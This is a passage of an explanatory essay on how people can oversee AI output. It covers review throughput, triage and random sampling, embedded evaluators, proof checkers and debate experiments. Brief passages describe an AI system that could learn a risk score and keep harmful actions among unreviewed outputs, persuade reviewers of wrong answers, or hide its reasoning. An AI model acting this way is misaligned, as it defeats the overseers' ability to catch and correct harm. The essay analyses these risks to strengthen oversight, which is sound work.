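| 20 | 190 | 20 | 19 | 39 |
| 40 | 780 | 10 | 39 | 49 |

Twenty reviewers finish the review in about a working week, and no larger or smaller group would finish sooner. An organisation that needed an answer in two days couldn't get it by hiring more people.

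It could instead have the reviewers talk to each other less. If the 40 reviewers formed eight teams of five, and only the team leaders compared notes across teams, the leaders would finish in 21 hours and everyone else in 14. But a fact known to one reviewer would have to pass through two leaders to reach another team. Groups already tend to overlook facts that only one member knows, and each summary along the way is another chance to lose them.

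Delphi panels cut the talking further, but the facilitator usually has to wait for the slowest reply. If each panellist has a 90% chance of answering within a week, the chance that everyone does is 59% for a panel of five and 12% for a panel of 20. A facilitator who sets a deadline and works with the replies that have arrived can finish a round in days, but loses any late answers.

### What happens when two committees review the same work

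Academic conferences avoid most of these problems because they review thousands of separate papers. Three or four people read each one and don't need to know about the rest. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, has twice tested how consistent the results are.

In 2014 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference sent 166 papers to two independent committees. Both committees accepted 22 papers and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. If each had accepted as many papers at random as it actually did, they would have disagreed on 39% of them. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

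The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues reported that the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and that a second round of reviewing would again have replaced about half of the accepted papers. The conference had received more than five times as many submissions as in 2014. Decisions had not been very consistent in 2014, and spreading the work over far more reviewers did not make them noticeably less consistent.

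Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later looked up how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no relationship with later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying the best ones. This is somewhat encouraging for oversight, where rejecting bad work matters more than ranking good work, but citations are a rough measure of quality.

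Because panels are inconsistent, a developer who could keep taking a rejected system to new panels would have a fair chance of eventually getting it approved. In 2014, the second committee accepted 21 (17%) of the 122 papers that the first had rejected. The organisation that commissions the reviews should therefore keep a record of earlier rejections and show it to the next panel after its members have made their first judgements.

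### When the work arrives faster

Conferences can recruit reviewers from among their authors, so more papers usually bring more reviewers. But AI raises output without adding people who could review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

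This is good news about quality, but it doesn't show that review kept up with output. If the share stays the same while output doubles, the company has to reverse twice as many changes. Developers also reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security weakness can go unnoticed for years. If the drop in review comments that Bodkin and colleagues found reflects less attention, such weaknesses are now easier to miss.

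Mathematicians faced a more sudden increase on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. If each of 300 results took three specialists a week to check, the work would total 900 person-weeks, or about 17 years for one person. Machine-checked proofs remove much of this checking where they exist, but people still have to read the results to learn from them and decide which ones matter.

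There may also be fewer people to check later results if many early-career mathematicians leave academia. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, October 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before the release, so the survey doesn't measure its effect.

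### Reviewing everything, a sample or the riskiest part

An organisation that can't review everything carefully has to decide what to leave out. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, ten of them dangerous, and a careful reviewer catches a dangerous output 80% of the time. The organisation has time for either 100 careful reviews or a quick look at all 1,000, which would catch perhaps 20% of the dangerous ones.

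| What people review | Dangerous outputs caught on average |
|---|---|
| All 1,000, carefully (ten times the available time) | 8 |
| All 1,000, quickly | 2 |
| A random 100, carefully | 0.8 |
| The 100 with the highest risk scores, if these include six dangerous ones | 4.8 |
| The 100 with the highest risk scores, if these include no dangerous ones | 0 |

Triage, which sends the riskiest outputs to people, can work best or worst here, depending on how good the risk score is. A system that could learn how the score works might keep its harmful actions among the outputs nobody reads.

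Random sampling catches few failures, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how many there are. If a random sample of 300 outputs contains no failures, and the reviewers would have recognised any, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all outputs are failures. A sample this size can't rule out rare disasters, because it would miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs about 97% of the time.

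Combining the two methods guards against a bad risk score. The organisation could spend 80 of its 100 reviews on the outputs with the highest scores and 20 on a random selection of the others. If failures keep turning up in the random selection, the score isn't working. Outputs that could do irreversible harm should get a full review whatever their score, since estimating the failure rate afterwards can't undo the harm.

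Triage saves much more review work with some AI systems than with others. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about hospital patients' records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had been injured within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave an answer and stated how confident it was. A rule then either accepted the answer or sent it to a clinician.

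Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to show with statistical confidence that people and AI together reached 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's answers and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was presumably a better guide to which answers were wrong. Over 10,000 such cases, choosing Sonnet 5 would save clinicians 960 reviews, even though it scored slightly lower on accuracy alone.

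Even the better agent needed people to review nearly a third of its work to gain about four percentage points, and 76% is a low target for medicine. Chatrath and colleagues choose the rule that meets the target with the least human review on one set of cases, then test it on new ones. An organisation would have to repeat that test for each new version of an agent, because an update could change how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy.

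### Outside reviewers inside AI companies

In late 2026, two leading AI companies began embedding outside reviewers in their organisations. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

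OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI systems. Each works on an agreed set of questions and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements divide a large review among several groups, which could leave gaps. If each assessor examines only its agreed questions, nobody may examine a risk that spans two assessors' questions. The companies also help choose the questions. A shared list of what each assessor has not examined would make such gaps easier to find.

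METR's October 20, 2026 review shows what outsiders can contribute. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report on high-stakes settings. Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

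An ordinary approval vote would have left out most of this. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, but METR's reason for agreeing stops applying as models become more capable. The review appeared about three months after the date the claim described. At the recent pace, the length of task that models can complete grows by nearly 80% in three months.

METR's access also let it see examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers with only the public version could have reasoned well and still trusted the monitoring too much.

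## Can reviewers recognise a correct answer they could not have produced?

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. Few people could say offhand which two numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 89 × 97 does. If all AI output were this easy to check, people could oversee systems far more capable than themselves. Machine-checked proofs are nearly this easy to check. But when nobody can check an answer so directly, people who judge a stronger AI system often do no better than if they had accepted all its answers.

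### When one correct member can carry a group

Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, spent decades studying how groups combine their members' answers into one. On mathematical problems, one member with the right answer can usually convince the rest, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, a correct member usually needs support from a second member who is also correct. On matters of judgement, such as how much money a jury should award, the group usually adopts the majority's answer.

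Laughlin explained the pattern by *demonstrability*, or how well someone with a correct answer can show others that it is correct. *The more the merrier?* notes that when demonstrability is high, people who failed to solve a problem will probably still recognise the solution once somebody proposes it. They may not recognise it when demonstrability is low.

This matters most when few members can find the answer. Suppose five people work on a problem independently before they meet:

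| Chance that each member finds the answer | Group is right if one correct member is enough | If it takes two | If it takes a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% | 1% |
| 20% | 67% | 26% | 6% |
| 40% | 92% | 66% | 32% |

A well-known card puzzle is a good example of high demonstrability. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

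According to *Due deference to denialism*, about 10% of people solve this puzzle alone, but the success rate rises to about 70% when groups exchange reasons. If groups succeeded only by adopting the answer of a member who had already solved it, 41% of groups of five and 65% of groups of ten would succeed. Some groups must therefore have worked out an answer that no member had at the start.

Giving the right answer isn't enough to persuade a mistaken majority. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* reports that the strength of the correct member's argument predicts whether the others change their minds, but the member's confidence does not.

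Prior beliefs can weaken the effect. The argument "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises, since the same reasoning would show that dogs are flowers. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, groups judged similar arguments better than individuals did, but their advantage was much smaller than on the card puzzle. Reviewers who already expect an AI system to be right could accept a bad argument for the same reason.

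AI assistance may help a group member who has the right answer prevail. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, nearly all groups with private AI facilitators chose the best candidate when at least one member knew enough to justify that choice.

### Groups against the best individuals

Groups that discuss a question often do worse than their best member, but Laughlin found an exception. In a 2006 experiment, each of the letters A to J stood for a different digit, and solvers had to work out which in as few turns as possible. On each turn, they proposed a sum in letters, such as A + D, and learned the answer in letters. They then guessed what one letter stood for and learned whether they were right.

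*Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems* (ScienceBlog) reports that groups of three, four and five beat the best of the same number of people working alone. The Psychologist adds that groups of four and five did no better than groups of three. Wiley and Jensen's *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006) also found that groups of three did better on number puzzles than pairs or the best of three individuals.

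Groups may be especially good at rejecting errors, which is an overseer's main job. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, people inferred a hidden rule from examples. Groups of four were only as good as the second-best of four individuals at finding the correct rule, but matched the best individual at avoiding rules the evidence had already contradicted.

These puzzles suited groups unusually well because everyone could see the evidence, and solvers of the code puzzle learned immediately whether a guess was right. A panel deciding whether an AI system is safe enough to release gets no such feedback.

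### What makes an answer demonstrable

In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out four conditions for demonstrability. The group must share a system of concepts, such as the rules of arithmetic. It must have enough information to reach the answer. Members who don't have the answer must know enough to recognise it. The member who has it needs the ability, the will and the time to show the others that it is right.

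*Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (Niccum, 2022) gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Feynman squeezed a piece of the rubber seal from a booster rocket in a clamp, put it in ice water, and showed that it didn't spring back. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had warned that cold might stop the seals from working. But they had only patchy data and no such demonstration, and their managers overruled them.

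When people review AI output, the system takes the place of the member who has the answer, and each condition can fail.

Reviewers can agree on what their terms mean more easily for code than for safety. Two engineers will agree on whether a program crashed, but they may mean different things by "safe enough to release". They can reduce this problem by agreeing on a test and a passing score before they see any results.

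Reviewers may also lack information that the developer has, as METR's reviewers found when they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report.

A panel may be unable to recognise a correct answer even when it has all the information. If its only cryptographer finds a flaw that the others can't understand, they have to decide whether to trust her. She may be able to demonstrate the flaw to other cryptographers, but this panel has to treat it as a matter of judgement, and a majority could overrule her.

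The condition about ability and will causes a different problem with AI. In Laughlin's experiments, members with wrong answers had no special skill at making them look right. An AI system might argue equally well for a right answer and a wrong one, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence that the answer is right. Reviewers need a test that a wrong answer would fail and enough time to apply it, which is hard to find when work arrives faster than people can review it.

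Organisations can use a questionnaire to ask members how well their group meets these conditions. Niccum describes how researchers wrote 42 statements for one, including a statement about whether members agreed on the group's aim, then had about 200 people rate how well each statement fitted the theory and kept the best 12. A panel could use the questionnaire to find where its discussions go wrong, but the results depend on members' impressions, and members can feel that they understand something when they don't.

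### What a proof checker settles

Computers can now check mathematical proofs. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code in a proof-checking language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel rejects the proof unless each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A reviewer doesn't have to follow the argument, so it makes little difference whether the proof came from a student or from an AI system far better at mathematics than any human.

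The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem in the code is the one that people care about. Suppose a company wants a proof that a program sorts lists correctly, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement. The statement should also have required the output to contain exactly the same entries as the input.

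Such mismatches are common enough to matter. Fewer than half of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a finding by the Xena project, a blog about Lean, that in around 38 of 290 papers with code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, OpenAI claims in one paper to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

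Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) argues that AI-written Lean code is real evidence only after it has passed some tests, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers. A reviewer must at least check that the code contains no "sorry", the word that tells Lean to skip a missing proof, and that it adds no convenient axioms. Lean itself can also be faulty, and Xena mentions a bug that could have let a false proof through. Running a proof through a second checker, written by different people, guards against such bugs.

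Still, none of the papers that OpenAI has had to retract came with Lean code. According to Xena, there have been three such retractions, all because of the same sign error.

A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof beside it is correct, because an AI system can change the argument while translating it. OpenAI produced a written proof and a formal one in Lean that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up, but Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two proofs don't correspond. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but someone who reuses a step from the written proof may be relying on something that no machine has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, so people can't fully automate the comparison of the two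 versions.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that believing a result because the proof checker Lean accepts it is basically an appeal to authority. He believes such results, but doesn't think he knows them until he has studied them and convinced himself. An overseer usually needs to know only that a result is true, and a well-tested checker is a better authority than most.

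People therefore have much less left to check, since a theorem that takes a page to state may take thousands of lines to prove. The work also suits a group, because one reviewer might notice a missing condition that another overlooks. Several reviewers could each translate the formal statement back into ordinary language without seeing the paper, then compare their versions with the paper's claim.

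Formal proof is also spreading to software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. As with the sorting program, people must still decide whether those are the properties that matter.

### What the experts still had to decide

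Two reviews in 2026 show how experts judge mathematics that they didn't produce.

The mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if you place *n* points on a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). Specialists had not settled the question in 80 years, but they could follow the proof once they had it. This is the situation Laughlin described, with an AI system as the group member who has the correct answer.

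The other review concerned lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about high-dimensional grids. Engineers are adopting it because future quantum computers could break older methods. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published results by an internal Claude model, including a faster quantum attack on some of these problems, with proofs checked in Lean. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) points out that the proofs can be formally correct even if the formal results don't match every published claim or the attack doesn't work in practice.

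The question for everyone else was whether the attack threatened the encryption they used. The proofs couldn't settle this, because they describe how the attack's cost grows as the problem gets larger. An invented example shows why that isn't enough. Suppose that for a lattice of size *n*, an old attack takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ *n*)²):

| Size of the lattice | Old attack | New attack |
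|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^1,280 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4,096 steps | 2^2,880 steps |

The new attack is enormously faster for large lattices and enormously slower for small ones.

Anthropic had shared the results on November 16 with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes as a newly formed panel of 21 experts. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that using the new attack against even the smallest versions of the two US standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations, under assumptions that favour the attacker. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation. The standards keep the relevant size fixed at 256 and gain security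 by adding components, so the new attack's advantage at large sizes doesn't carry over to them directly.

CIRG could support that conclusion with a calculation, but it relied on judgement when it predicted that somebody would soon improve the attack and when it advised continuing to adopt the new standards while developing alternatives based on different mathematics. Ryan (2026) expected that it would take weeks or months to work out what the results mean for the standards (*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). On December 3, NIST, the US agency that sets the standards, said it remained confident in them (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, December 2026).

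The panel also used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost. If those models shared a blind spot with the one that found the attack, they could have missed the same improvement. CIRG didn't say how its members divided the work or whether any disagreed.

Such reviews may become routine. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. But neither the unit distance review nor CIRG's was an experiment, so they don't show whether nine mathematicians or 21 cryptographers would judge a result more reliably than three.

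### Judges who hear both sides

Most questions about AI systems have no proof checker. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. The three researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. If so, a judge who could never have found the correct answer might still recognise it.

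The early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues asked people difficult questions about long texts that they had little time to read. Short arguments for both answers did not make them more accurate. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters, and human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help.

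In the later two experiments, debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see that a quotation was genuine. This made part of each argument demonstrable. A debate about whether an AI system might behave badly next year would offer fewer facts that the judge could verify.

Other researchers had AI systems write critiques. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in summaries when a model pointed out possible ones. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested a model that criticised code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer that didn't exist. A critique can help even an inexpert reviewer, because checking a reported bug is easier than finding it.

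In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on controversial claims about which many judges already had strong opinions. Judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, but those who had started with mistaken beliefs gained less.

The judges in all these experiments worked alone, so the results don't show what a panel would gain from debate or critiques, or whether its members would make the same mistakes after hearing the same arguments.

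### Reviewers who could simply accept the answer

In many debate experiments, researchers told the single adviser to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusted it completely would have scored 50%. Real AI systems usually give the answer they favour, which is often right, so it is much harder for a judge to score better than someone who simply trusts them.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI alone. The losses were largest on decisions, while tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The combination tended to beat both partners when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, which is the case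 scalable oversight is meant for. The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023, and those from the last two years of that period showed no clear overall effect. Most studied individuals, so they too provide little evidence about panels.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments closer to real oversight. Participants again worked alone, and they knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions, which covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

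In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's initial answer. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading them didn't clearly improve overall accuracy, but it helped when the model was wrong.

Seventy-two conversations ended with the right answer even though the model's first answer was wrong. In 40 of them, people caught the model contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. In another 20, the model simply changed its answer when they asked. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a system that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

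The second experiment gave reviewers much better conditions. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to judge 48 GPT-4 answers over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per answer. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Neither group did better than a reviewer who simply accepted every answer, who would have been right 75% of the time.

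Researching the questions made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have treated evidence for any part of its explanation as evidence for its conclusion. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answers also averaged 73%, and the best two of them outscored all 106 who had seen the answers. The group was small, and its two worst members did very badly, but the result supports having reviewers form a view before they see the AI's answer.

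Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people helped by a model beat the model alone. On factual exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may therefore have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy will work less well as models come to know everything their reviewers know.

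There is also an arithmetical reason why review becomes harder to justify as systems improve. Suppose a question has two possible answers and an AI system is right with probability *a*. A reviewer wrongly rejects a share *f* of its right answers and catches a share *c* of its wrong ones. She improves on accepting everything only if

(1 − *a*)*c* > *af*

If she wrongly rejects just 2% of right answers, she needs to catch at least this many wrong ones to break even:

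| The AI system is right | Wrong answers she must catch |
|---|---|
| 75% | 6% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 38% |
| 98% | 98% |
| 99% | more than all of them |

This treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a dangerous answer is 100 times worse than rejecting a good one, even a reviewer of the 99% system needs to catch only about 2% of the wrong answers. Overseers should therefore focus on cases where a wrong approval would do the most harm, and experimenters should report both people's overall accuracy and how many of the AI's mistakes they catch.

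### Debate in front of a group

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) noted in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that existing debate experiments had used one judge at a time. They tested groups, recruiting 507 people. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the participants began with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing answers in three short turns each.

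| Who decided | Right at first | Right after the AI's arguments | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, with a single AI adviser | 51% | 49% | none held |
| One person, after a debate | 41% | 58% | none held |
| A majority vote after a debate | 43% | 63% | none held |
| A vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% | none held |
| People who then discussed the debate together | 52% | 63% | 62% |
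| A person who then discussed it with two AI models | 50% | 54% | 57% |

Debate helped, but grouping the judges added little. Carro and colleagues calculated what groups would have decided from the answers of people in the other conditions, rather than holding separate votes. Individually, those people were right about 61% of the time after the debate. A majority vote raised that only to 63%, while three independent judges of that ability should reach about 67%. Perhaps the same arguments misled several members at once.

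Debate may still be needed to make a vote useful. Most participants were wrong beforehand, and the jury theorem shows that pooling the votes of people who are usually wrong makes the result less accurate. Debate raised the share of participants who were right above 50%.

Weighting votes by confidence did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Confidence was still somewhat informative, as judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74% of the time. An overseeing group could use confidence ratings to decide which cases need a closer look.

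Discussion didn't help, although "truth wins" suggests it might. The groups had only two to four members, three to ten minutes, and no way to look anything up. They heard arguments but had no demonstration, like Feynman's with the ice water, to settle the matter.

Panels of AI judges also had trouble recognising correct answers. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of copies that didn't have to agree, a model that alone held the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while a model that alone held a wrong answer corrected itself 18% of the time. Discussion did help panels of seven drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58% to 64%.

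These questions were much easier than those in real oversight. Each had two possible answers and required no long chain of reasoning. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them. Even after the debate, about a third of the decisions made under the best procedure were wrong.

### When the gap grows

A judge can learn something new from a debate only if the debaters know more than the judge. Ethan Elasky and colleagues tested this with AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But if the debaters know far more than the judge, the judge may be unable to follow their arguments.

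*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures how oversight changes with the gap. It uses Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. A player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of 11. Joshua Engels and colleagues had AI models of different abilities play four games that imitate oversight, and then calculated how often weaker models would successfully oversee ones 400 points stronger:

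| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The rates fell further with stronger systems. The calculations allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every step must succeed, so adding steps can make the chain less reliable.

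Debate's lead may be partly an artefact. Recchia and colleagues point out that its questions stayed at the same difficulty while the models improved, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. Because all the overseers were AI models, the figures don't show how quickly a panel of people would fall behind.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so reviewers are also losing a source of evidence.

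Repeating a weak check can make up for its weakness if the rounds are independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who checks one model's answer over several rounds. It accounts for how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these rates are 30% and 10%. A false claim then survives one round at most 40% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about 1% of the time. But if the person's mistakes also cause 10% of true claims to fail each round, 41% of true claims will fail at least one of the five rounds.

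A single reviewer who misunderstands a concept may repeat the mistake in every round. Five reviewers with different training might not all make it, which is a reason to use a group. But a group would not help if a false claim could pass all their checks for the same reason.
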